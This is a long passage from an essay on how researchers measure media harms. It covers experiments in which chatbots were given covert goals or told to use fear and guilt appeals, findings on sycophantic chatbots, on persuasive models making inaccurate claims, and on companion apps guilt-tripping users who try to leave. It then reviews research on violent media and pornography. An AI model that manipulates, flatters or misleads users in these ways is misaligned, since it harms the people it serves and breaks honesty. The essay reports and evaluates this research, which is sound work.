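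In the shopping scenarios, the 233 participants shifted to a harmful option in 61% of cases after talking to the manipulative chatbot and in 28% after talking to the neutral one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates. Most people described even the manipulative chatbots as helpful.

These differences are large, but the scoring probably inflates the percentages. Sabour and colleagues also counted switches between harmful options as harmful shifts, even a switch from the scam to the subscription. Their main tests treated each person's three decisions as independent, which exaggerates the precision of the results, although the effect was also clear in a model that allowed for differences between people. And since participants were choosing for an imaginary user, a careless choice had no consequences for them.

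### Adding small sums of money

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments by a Google DeepMind team in which participants had something to lose. The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, used the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a chatbot with a covert goal of winning them over to one side and instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to a chatbot with the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

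The researchers then asked participants to act on their views. In the policy experiments, people could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that shared their final opinion. In the investment experiments, they could stake about an extra dollar on the strategy they had chosen, and in the health experiments they could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and participants learned this in a debriefing that ended with a compulsory quiz.

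| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

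The rows on changed views cover only people who began on the opposite side. Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. With the most manipulative investment chatbot, 327 people changed funds and 175 did not, so the odds of changing were 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87. Among card readers, the odds were 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4, even though the share who changed funds was not quite twice as high with the chatbot. The odds ratios were 2.1 for policy and 1.4 for health.

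Much of this effect may be ordinary persuasion. Unlike a card, a chatbot can answer questions, which might by itself explain the investment results. Comparing the two chatbots with each other is a better way to isolate manipulation. In that comparison, the health experiments were the only ones where instructions to manipulate significantly raised the share of people who changed their minds. The instructions also strengthened some existing views about investments and supplements. As in Sabour's study, giving a chatbot a hidden goal seems to matter more than giving it a list of tactics.

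Changing people's minds also doesn't necessarily harm them. The chatbot argued for the safer fund with some participants and for the riskier one with others, and either might suit a particular investor. Sabour and colleagues decided beforehand which choices were bad, so their task comes closer to measuring harm than the DeepMind experiments, which measure influence.

### Political persuasion

The largest experiments are about politics, where chatbots usually argue their case openly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group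 had none.

The average chatbot moved people by 9.4 points on the agreement scale. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A ten-point shift doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

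Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. But the false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims, though it still leaves listeners with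 false beliefs.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an American experiment in which more than 2,000 adults talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, the main candidates for president in 2024. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). One of the researchers told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect". About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a referee's summary in the paper's peer review file. The effect is smaller than in the British experiments, probably because people hold firmer views about famous politicians than about individual policies.

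Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that accuracy was a problem here too, especially when chatbots supported right-wing positions. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. We can therefore learn about open persuasion from this experiment, but very little about covert persuasion.

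### The choice of comparison

Much of the evidence on sycophancy also comes from short tasks. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise. The researchers also found that commercial chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

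In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the social scientist Ben Tappin accepts that the study measured the difference between two kinds of chatbot, but he objects to treating that difference as the harm that sycophantic AI does to society. In one experiment, the comparison chatbot was instructed to regard the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without the sycophantic chatbot, few people would have taken their quarrel to such a critic. Most would probably have talked to a partner or friend, who might have taken their side even more readily than a chatbot. The human responses used for the 49% figure came from strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, not friends.

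The choice of comparison can reverse the result. In an invented example, people rate their willingness to apologise at 4 out of 7 after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, 5 after talking to the critical one and 3.5 after talking to a loyal friend. The sycophantic chatbot lowers willingness by 1 point if it replaces the critical chatbot, but raises it by half a point if it replaces the friend.

Tappin, who co-wrote the British persuasion study, applies the same argument to his own field. Chatbots have a large effect on opinions compared with no message and a smaller one compared with written text, while comparisons with video advertisements give mixed results. In the British study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tappin thought that reliable comparisons with trained human persuaders were still missing. *AI out-persuades expert humans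 in text-based dialogue* (2026) now provides one, and its human persuaders included four world debating champions. The paper does not show how a chatbot would compare with a doorstep canvasser.

The choice also matters in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Tappin found no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines.

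Tappin's objection is strongest against claims about what chatbots do to society as a whole. It is weaker when the question is whether a company could have built a safer product, as in Knox and colleagues' second comparison. For that question, the comparison with a loyal friend is irrelevant, although a neutral chatbot would be a fairer alternative than a hostile one. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues included both a neutral chatbot and a group without one, so it could address both questions. Tappin also concedes that the real alternative is hard to establish and may change. For example, once everybody uses chatbots, friends may be less available to talk because they are using chatbots too.

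### Counting manipulative replies

Researchers can avoid risk to participants altogether by having a second language model play the user, sending a chatbot scripted messages, or examining its replies in existing conversations. These methods provide evidence about what a chatbot says, but researchers need further evidence to show what happens to the people who read it.

The DeepMind team tested chatbots on political topics with both simulated and real users. When the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, 65% of its replies to simulated users contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30% of its replies to real people. When it was given only a covert goal, the figures were 22% and 9%. A company that relied on simulated users would therefore have overestimated how often its model tries to manipulate real people.

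How often a chatbot tried to manipulate people was also a poor guide to whether it succeeded. One chatbot used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other, but people changed their political views about equally often after talking to either. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, but they may not have caused it, since the chatbot may have turned to guilt when it was already losing the argument. The counts are also imperfect because another language model labelled the tactics, and on a set of difficult cases its labels agreed with those of human raters only 57% of the time.

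Audits of real conversations avoid the problem of artificial users. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1 and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. When users disclosed distress, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika tended to ask questions. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set limits or referred them elsewhere. Some users may have felt these replies were cold, and others may have seen a therapist because of them, but we can't determine how the replies affected users from the text alone.

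De Freitas and colleagues, whose loneliness experiments produced favourable results, have also documented emotional appeals that AI companions make when users say goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these appeals kept people in the conversation longer, more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment. Unlike an audit, these experiments measure what people do. But they show only that people stay a little longer in one conversation, not that they become unable to give up the app.

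### From the task to the harm

Several features of these tasks probably exaggerate the danger. One is that researchers pay people for their attention. Participants in the British study could collect their fee after two turns, but most conversations went on much longer, so many people seem to have been interested. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would hold such demanding conversations outside a survey. Suppose a campaign offers everyone in a town a chatbot that moves its users by 9.4 points, and 2% accept. The average shift across the town is 0.19 points, and if 40% of that lasts a month, less than 0.08 points remain. A short video that moves viewers by only 1 point but reaches half the town has a larger immediate effect, an average shift of 0.5 points.

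Low stakes probably exaggerate the danger too, because people think harder when they have more to lose. In the DeepMind policy experiments, the more manipulative chatbot raised the share of opponents who changed sides by 18 percentage points, but the share of people who signed a petition by only about 7 points and the share who donated by 3. The difference in donations was too small to rule out chance. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer actions from attitudes, actions that cost money from free ones, or decisions about a pension from decisions about a dollar.

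Other features of these experiments probably hide some of the danger. An experimental task lasts minutes, whereas an AI companion may talk to its user every day for a year and learn what she is ashamed of. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded people with mental illness, but this may have removed those who are easiest to exploit. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship and romance among the settings they did not study.

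Participants who guess a study's purpose could bias it in either direction. Some will resist the chatbot, while others will go along with it because they think the researchers want them to. In Sabour's shopping scenarios, 29% of those who talked to the chatbot that had the list of tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% for the simpler manipulative version and none for the neutral one.

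Nobody can work out from first principles how these errors add up, so researchers need to validate the task by checking whether its scores predict harm outside the laboratory. Psychologists faced the same problem with laboratory measures of aggression. Researchers could give a shopping task to several thousand people and, with their consent, record how much money they lose to scams over the following year. If 6% of the quarter most easily swayed in the task lost money, compared with 2% of the least easily swayed quarter, the task would have identified vulnerable people.

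If people who are swayed by a chatbot in a laboratory task later lose more money, that doesn't show that the task can identify dangerous chatbots, because people who are easily swayed may lose money to any salesman. To test whether it can, researchers would need to score many chatbots on the task and find out whether similar people are harmed more by the chatbots that score higher. A more convincing test would start with a safeguard that lowers a chatbot's score in the laboratory. The company would give the safeguard to a random half of its users and see whether they lose less money or make fewer purchases they regret than the other half.

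Sabour, Akbulut, Hackenburg and their colleagues report no such test of their tasks. Akbulut and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy for harm and acknowledge that an online experiment is removed from real life. Google has nevertheless used earlier results from this method in its published safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. A high score on such a task is good evidence that a model can influence people, but a company or regulator can't yet use it to estimate how many of them would come to harm. In the British study, some of the influence remained after one month, but the follow-up only measured the same political opinions again, not anything people had done because of them.

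## What did decades of research on violent media teach?

Long before chatbots, psychologists wanted to know whether violent films, and later violent video games, make people violent. They couldn't provoke serious violence in an experiment, so they measured harmless substitutes, such as how loud a noise a volunteer would play to a stranger or how much hot sauce she would make him eat. After more than a hundred experiments on violent games, they still disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from decisions that AI researchers now face too, such as how to score a task and how small an effect can be and still matter.

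### Noise blasts and hot sauce

Psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour intended to harm a person who wants to avoid that harm. This covers acts ranging from a stabbing to a threatening face. McCarthy and Elson (2018) point out in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms* that the mildest act that is unmistakably aggressive is probably about as harmful as the worst act a laboratory may permit. Researchers have therefore settled for milder acts, and have argued ever since about whether these count as aggression.

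The most common measure is the competitive reaction time task. The psychologist Stuart Taylor introduced it in 1967 with electric shocks, which later researchers replaced with bursts of noise. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling et al., 2021) describes a typical version. A participant believes she is racing another person to click on a rectangle when it turns red. Before each round, she sets the volume and duration of the noise her opponent will hear if he loses, from zero up to 100 decibels and five seconds. If she loses, she hears a blast that her opponent supposedly chose. There is no opponent, and the computer follows a fixed list of wins, losses and noises. After 25 or 30 rounds, the researcher turns her settings into an aggression score. In a study of violent media, she would have played a violent or non-violent game just before the task.

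In the hot sauce task, researchers tell a participant that another volunteer, who usually doesn't exist, dislikes spicy food. The participant then decides how much hot sauce that person must eat. Improbable Research's *The Hot Sauce Paradigm* (2011) quotes the four psychologists who described the method in 1999. They wanted to let people do something that could cause "direct and unambiguous physical harm" while keeping ethical concerns to a minimum.

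Some evidence suggests that the noise task measures aggression. Lobbestael and colleagues cite studies in which people chose harsher blasts after a provocation or after drinking alcohol, as one would expect if the task works. But people can have other motives for choosing a loud blast. McCarthy and Elson note that a participant can't talk to her opponent, apologise or propose a truce, so she may send one very loud blast as a warning. She may also want to win, and the instructions in Lobbestael's version mention that the noise could affect the opponent's performance in the next round.

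### One experiment, three conclusions

A researcher who has recorded the volume and duration of 25 noise blasts has to decide how to turn those 50 numbers into an aggression score. She could average the volumes, multiply volume by duration, count only the loudest blasts, or use only the first round, before the opponent has provoked the participant. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 scoring methods in published work and tried them on their own data.

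In one of their experiments, 84 people played a modified version of the shooting game Unreal Tournament 3 for 12 minutes. Half used a grenade launcher and saw gory deaths, while the other half used a toy gun that fired tennis balls. In the table, a p-value below 0.05 means the difference was statistically significant.

| Score from the noise task | p-value | Conclusion about the violent game |
|---|---|---|
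| Average volume | 0.074 | No significant effect |
| Average volume after losing a round | 0.045 | More aggression |
| Average duration | 0.334 | No significant effect |
| Volume in the first round | 0.779 | No significant effect |
| Number of loud blasts (8 to 10) | below 0.001 | More aggression |
| Number of quiet blasts (1 to 3) | 0.002 | Less aggression |

People who had played the violent game chose both the highest and lowest volumes more often than the others did, so their average volume was nearly the same. A researcher could have used this experiment to argue that violent games increase aggression, reduce it or have no effect.

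When researchers can choose among several scores, a false positive is likely even if there is no real effect. If 13 scores were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The real figure is lower because the scores overlap, but it is still well above 5%. This can happen without cheating. Elson and colleagues believe researchers made most changes to the task in good faith, though often without explaining them. In a later count, Elson found 157 scoring methods in 130 publications, and most of the methods appeared only once.

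The choice of scoring method doesn't always matter much. Hyatt, Chester and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms*, found that the task's correlations with personality traits varied only slightly between methods. The choice matters most when the effect is small, because a slightly different score can then change whether the result is statistically significant.

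Lobbestael and colleagues have since proposed a standard based on data from 423 people. It averages the rounds before the opponent's first blast separately from the rounds after it. The split makes sense because people tend to copy their opponent. In the largest experiment that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, the opponent's previous setting accounted for about a third of the variation in a participant's choices. Researchers still use the task, and *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression* describes a recent experiment with Lobbestael's online version. Because a standard only helps if researchers commit to it, Hyatt (2025), in *A Morally Driven Case for Increasing Methodological Rigor in Aggression Science*, urges his colleagues to share their code and preregister their studies, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data.

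### The experiments that nobody published

For a time, a large meta-analysis seemed to have settled the dispute. *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (Anderson and colleagues, 2010) pooled experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies, and concluded that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings. The correlation (r) between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour was about 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1. If half of a group plays violent games and half does not, an r of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (SD) in average aggressive behaviour between the two halves.

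But a meta-analysis can pool only the studies that researchers can find. Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones. With 25 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.55 SD to be significant, while with 400, about 0.14 SD is enough. Suppose that violent games have no effect and that journals publish only significant results in the expected direction. Every published small experiment will then report an effect of at least 0.55 SD and every large one an effect of at least 0.14 SD, so pooling them will produce convincing but false evidence that violent games have an effect.

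This bias makes published effects larger in small experiments than in large ones. Statisticians can fit a line through the published results and extend it to estimate the result of a perfectly precise experiment. The correction is uncertain because small experiments may have larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as a more intense procedure.

*Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder, 2017) applied several methods of this kind to Anderson's data. It found substantial publication bias in the experiments on aggressive behaviour and feelings, and after correction the effect on behaviour was very small. The correlations from surveys showed little sign of bias, but surveys taken at a single time can't show whether violent games make people more aggressive or aggressive people prefer violent games.

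### Following young people over time

Longitudinal studies can partly address that problem by adjusting for each child's initial aggression. In *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression*, Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) pooled 24 such studies of more than 17,000 young people, with follow-ups of three months to four years. They counted only physical aggression, such as hitting, because critics had complained that earlier reviews relied on aggressive thoughts and words. They estimated that a child who played 1 SD more violent games than average was later about 0.11 SD more aggressive than earlier behaviour predicted (estimate 0.113, 95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.128). With more control variables, the estimate fell to 0.078.

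Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, repeated the analysis with 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They argued that Prescott's team had missed several studies and, for some of those it included, had entered larger effects than the original papers reported. They estimated the effect at 0.059, with an interval from 0.034 to 0.084. They then split the studies by method.

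| Feature of the study | Estimate with it | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized measure of aggression | 0.026 | 0.113 |
| Clinically validated measure of aggression | −0.005 | 0.070 |
| Independent ratings of how violent the games were | 0.028 | 0.079 |

In the ten studies that followed the most good practices, the estimate was 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. These comparisons were exploratory, and only five samples had a clinically validated measure, so the size of each gap is uncertain. Christopher Ferguson, one of the three authors, is a prominent sceptic and wrote both of the preregistered longitudinal studies in the analysis, one with a colleague. Still, all the gaps are in the same direction. If violent games caused aggression and poor questionnaires only added noise, better questionnaires should have produced a larger estimate.

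### Why the same number looked large and small

The estimates of 0.078 and 0.059 are close, but Prescott's team concluded that violent games have a meaningful long-term effect, while Drummond's concluded that they don't. One reason is that the same number can be made to look trivial or alarming.

A correlation of 0.059 seems negligible because it accounts for only 0.059², or about 0.35%, of the variation in aggression between young people. If there are as many players as non-players, the same correlation corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 SD between the two groups. If aggression also follows a bell curve and the most aggressive 1% of non-players are dangerous, shifting the whole curve up by 0.12 SD would put 1.37% of players above the same threshold. That would be 3,700 extra dangerous teenagers per million players, which seems like a public health problem. Both calculations are correct,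 but the second measures harm from the games only if they cause the whole gap and shift everyone equally.

Drummond and colleagues doubt that violent games cause aggression. A boy who answers frankly may admit to both more violent games and more fights than a boy who wants to look good, which creates a correlation even if the games have no effect. To guard against this, they decided in advance to treat any correlation below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful effect, a threshold researchers call the smallest effect of interest. Even the paper's reviewers disagreed over the threshold, with one arguing for about 0.04 and another for as high as 0.2.

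According to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data*, the statisticians Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele compared three of the competing meta-analyses and found that most of the estimated effects in each were above zero but small. Mathur and VanderWeele saw considerable agreement about the data, but none about how large an effect must be to matter outside a study.

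Professional bodies still had to take a position on violent media. According to *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*, the association linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime, and many scholars objected that even this overstated the evidence. *Screen Violence and Youth Behavior*, written by a separate group of experts, called the evidence of short-term harm "compelling" and also saw evidence of long-term harm. Part of the problem is that psychologists may count blasting someone with loud noise in a laboratory as "aggression", while parents may take the word to mean assault.

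### Studies with fewer ways to go wrong

Researchers have since removed some of these weaknesses one at a time. Hilgard (2019) points out in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio* that violent games are often also more competitive or frustrating than the calm games they are compared with, so the violence may not be what affects people. His team gave 275 male students versions of one shooting game that differed in violence and difficulty, and measured a single outcome, how aggressively the students behaved afterwards. Neither violence nor difficulty affected it.

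Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, addressed both flexible analysis and publication bias. Their study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the results whatever they were. They interviewed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 about the games they had recently played. Official age ratings determined which games were violent, and a parent or other carer judged the teenager's behaviour, so neither measure depended on the teenager's own opinion. They found no association between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour. Because they measured everything only once, they can't rule out a slow effect masked by some other difference between the families.

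Przybylski and Weinstein also showed that researchers can be as flexible in how they measure exposure as in how they measure the outcome. In one paper on a large study of children in Singapore, researchers measured violent gaming with three questions, one of which asked how often players helped each other and was scored in reverse. In a later paper, they used the same data but chose four questions, two of them new, and scored violent and non-violent content separately.

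Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, ran one of the few trials to last longer than an afternoon. They randomly assigned adults to play either the violent game Grand Theft Auto V or the peaceful game The Sims 3 every day for two months, or to play nothing. They tested aggression, empathy, mood and much else before and after this period, and again two months later. Only 3 of 208 statistical tests pointed towards harm, when chance alone would produce about ten significant results. But each group had only about 25 people, so a single comparison of final scores could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 SD or larger. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic change in ordinary adults. It can't rule out a gap of 0.12 SD, and it included no children.

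The evidence on young children remains observational. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) reports that boys who watched violent television before starting school reported more aggressive behaviour 11 years later, such as hitting someone to get something. Parents had reported the viewing and the boys reported the behaviour, so one person's way of answering questions can't explain the link. But households that let small children watch violent programmes may still differ from others in ways that no statistical adjustment captures.

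### What happened on the weekends of violent films

Economists instead looked at crime itself. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared American cinema audiences with police records from 1995 to 2004. This is a natural experiment because studios' release schedules change how many people watch violent films each weekend, for reasons largely unrelated to how violent people would otherwise be.

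Dahl and DellaVigna found that for every extra million people who watched a violent film on a given day, violent crime fell by 1.1% to 1.3% between six in the evening and midnight. This was partly because people sitting in a cinema can't start fights elsewhere. Violent crime fell even more between midnight and six in the morning, after the audience had left, probably because people who had spent the evening at the cinema had drunk less. The researchers estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend, and they found no sign that violent crime rose in the following three weeks.

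In *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (2016), Scott Cunningham, Benjamin Engelstätter and Michael Ward did a similar study of games, comparing sales of the 30 best-selling games with American crime records from 2005 to 2011. When violent games sold well, crime did not rise and may have fallen. Sales are a rougher measure than cinema attendance, because buyers may leave a game unplayed or stay home playing it for months.

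These results are compatible with the laboratory experiments because the two kinds of study make different comparisons. An experimenter compares a violent film with a calm film of the same length. The economists compared a night of violent entertainment with whatever its audience would otherwise have done, which for some young men was drinking. A violent film could make these men more aggressive than a calm film would and still lead to less violence than a night of drinking.

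Crime can also fall on the weekend a violent film is showing even if such films slowly make some viewers more aggressive. In an invented example, a country without violent films has 10,000 assaults every weekend. Years of watching violent films make some people more aggressive, which raises the number to 10,500. But a violent hit keeps enough of these people off the streets to prevent 1,000 assaults, so weekends with a hit have 9,500. An economist who compares weekends with and without a hit will correctly find that hits prevent 1,000 assaults, but she will miss the 500 extra assaults because they raise the number on both kinds of weekend. If half of all weekends have a hit, the average is 10,000, the same as without violent films, even though the films have made some people more aggressive.

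Longitudinal studies can test whether such slow harm exists. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in studies with longer follow-ups, which is some evidence against it.

### In court

In 2011, the US Supreme Court considered this research in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* and struck down, by seven votes to two, a California law banning the sale of violent video games to children. The majority held that because games are a form of speech, the state had to show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children, and that ambiguous proof was not enough.

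Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the studies showed at best a correlation with "minuscule real-world effects", such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after a game, presumably a reference to the noise-blast task. He added that Craig Anderson, the psychologist whose research California relied on, had admitted finding similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer found the same literature strong enough to let legislators act. He conceded that he lacked the expertise to say which experts were right, but deferred to the public health associations that had warned of a risk.

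The justices disagreed mainly about which side should lose when the evidence is uncertain. Scalia demanded proof of causation, which is hard to provide when ethics rules forbid the experiment that would supply it. But researchers had also weakened California's case by relying on a task whose connection to real violence they had never firmly established.

### Applying this to chatbots

Researchers who study AI companions can decide how to score outcomes before they recruit anyone. In a trial on dependence, they could count minutes of use, days of use, messages sent after midnight or failed attempts to cut down. They should publish the exact formula for one main score, the reasons for excluding a participant, and the definition of an AI companion user, since the Singapore study shows that exposure can be defined as flexibly as outcome. If they also calculate other scores, they can print them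 all in one table, as Elson's team did, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of score. For manipulation tasks, they should also decide in advance whether moving from one bad product to another counts as harm.

They can also agree with their critics on the smallest effect that matters, before either side has seen the results. The effect matters if the whole confidence interval lies above that threshold, and is too small to matter if the whole interval lies below it. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the study is inconclusive. With Drummond's interval of 0.034 to 0.084, the effect is negligible at a threshold of 0.10, inconclusive at 0.04 and important at 0.02, so researchers who pick the threshold afterwards can reach whichever conclusion they prefer. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the interval for the difference between warm and cold chatbots'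 effects on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 SD, which would rule out a difference of 0.10 SD but not one of 0.03 SD. The threshold should depend on the harm, because a shift of 0.05 SD in mood may be unimportant, while a much smaller change in the risk of suicide would matter.

Finally, researchers need to say whether they are studying individuals or a population. Suppose self-harm falls across a country in the month a popular companion app appears, because many lonely people now have something to do in the evening. The app could still be unsafe for a teenager who uses it for four hours a day. Even if researchers proved that it harms her, a ban might not reduce self-harm nationally, because some other users might spend those evenings drinking or on a forum that encourages self-harm. Her parents need to know how the app affects her, while a legislator needs to know how it affects the population,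 and a study that can measure one effect often can't measure the other.

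## What did research on pornography teach?

Pornography resembles AI companions more closely than violent games do. People usually watch it alone, they choose how much to watch, and some use it in place of a partner. Because it is generally illegal to show it to children, nobody can run a trial on teenagers. The two products are also starting to overlap. *AgeKey and the Potential Emergence of American-Style Age Verification* (Jones and Morell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Researchers have spent more than fifty years on the main dispute about pornography, which is whether it makes men more likely to commit sexual violence.

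### Six weeks of films

Most early experimenters showed volunteers one film and tested them immediately afterwards. Zillmann (1986) objected in *Effects of Prolonged Consumption of Pornography* that some effects might fade within hours, while others might appear only after repeated viewing. He and Jennings Bryant had therefore brought 160 students into the laboratory once a week for six weeks. At each session, some students watched six pornographic films, others watched three pornographic and three harmless films, and others watched only harmless films. None of the films showed violence or coercion.

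Three weeks after the last session, the students took part in what they thought was an unrelated study for the American Bar Association. They read about the rape of a hitchhiker and recommended a prison sentence. Those who had seen the most pornography recommended sentences about half as long as those who had seen none. Women recommended longer sentences than men overall, but heavy viewing made both groups more lenient.

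The delay and the disguise make this a better experiment than most of its time, but other researchers had mixed success in repeating it. Daniel Linz and Carol Krafka each ran similar studies and found no appreciable change in recommended punishments. Zillmann and Bryant's students may have guessed the connection, because the same experimenter ran both parts in the same building. Bryant tested this by varying the experimenter and the building, and recommended sentences were still shorter after pornography when both had changed.

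Zillmann blamed the failed replications on procedure. In the cases Linz and Krafka used, it was unclear whether a rape had happened. Their participants also answered questions about their sympathy for the victim before giving a verdict, which may have made them more sympathetic. These explanations are plausible, but he offered them after seeing the results, and the successful replication came from his co-author.

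### Sex or violence?

Other psychologists tried to find out whether the sex or the violence in pornography led to aggression. In an experiment published in 1980, Edward Donnerstein showed 120 male students a neutral film, a sexual one or one that combined sex with violence. The men could then give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Those who had seen the violent pornography gave women the strongest shocks. In later work, he and his colleagues added a film with violence but no sex, and it led to more aggression against women than a film with sex but no violence.

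Neil Malamuth and James Check moved the exposure out of the laboratory. They sent 271 students to ordinary cinema screenings of either neutral films or films that showed violence against women as having favourable consequences. Several days later, the students answered a questionnaire in class that had no apparent link to the films. Men who had seen the violent films were more accepting of violence against women, while women who had seen them tended to be less accepting.

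Although this seemed to suggest that violence was to blame, Zillmann described an experiment by James Weaver which suggests that the portrayal of women can matter even without violence. Participants watched scenes and then recommended a punishment for a rapist. Those who had seen women portrayed as sexually insatiable recommended prison terms 37% shorter than those who had seen neutral scenes. The reduction was 28% after scenes of rape or of terrorized women, and an insignificant 11% after scenes of lovers enjoying sex.

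The two camps also read the same experiment differently. Linz showed men violent "slasher" films, films about teenage sex, or nonviolent pornography, and then a mock rape trial. Zillmann cited an early account in which all three kinds of film made men see the victim as less injured. When Linz and his colleagues published the study in 1988, they reported that only the slasher films had reduced sympathy for the victim.

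### Can a debriefing undo the effect?

Researchers whose experiments might have made students more tolerant of rape had a duty to correct this. Malamuth and Check tested whether a debriefing could do so. Some students read a pornographic story about a rape, followed by a debriefing that explained why common beliefs about rape are false. Others read a story about consenting sex. About ten days later, in an apparently unrelated survey, the debriefed students accepted some of these beliefs less than the other students did.

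The result is reassuring about attitudes after a single story, but it is weaker evidence about six weeks of films. The students may also have learned which answers were respectable. Zillmann doubted that "mere talk" could reverse physical changes. In an earlier experiment, men became less aroused by pornography after three weeks of exposure to it, and they had only partly recovered eight weeks later.

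A successful debriefing also limits what researchers can learn. They can't find out how long an attitude would have lasted if they have already corrected it, and they can't ethically send half the participants home uncorrected. The same applies to the AI manipulation experiments by Sabour's team and Google DeepMind. Researchers could at least test those debriefings as Malamuth and Check tested theirs, by asking participants about the same beliefs ten days later. DeepMind's compulsory quiz shows only that people understood the correction that day.

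### When countries legalized pornography

Criminologists could study rape itself, using police records. In *Real-life World Effects of Pornography* (1999), Milton Diamond describes the method, which is to find a society where pornography went from illegal and scarce to legal and plentiful, and see what happened to sex crimes.

Denmark legalized all pornography in 1969. Reported sex crimes in Copenhagen had fallen sharply over the preceding decade, as pornography became easier to get, and many people credited pornography. Berl Kutchinsky, the Danish criminologist who collected the figures, argued in *The Politics of Pornography Research* (1992) that most of the decline happened because people had come to regard minor offences as less serious and reported fewer of them. He thought the fall was real only for peeping and physical offences against children. Reported rape neither rose nor fell.

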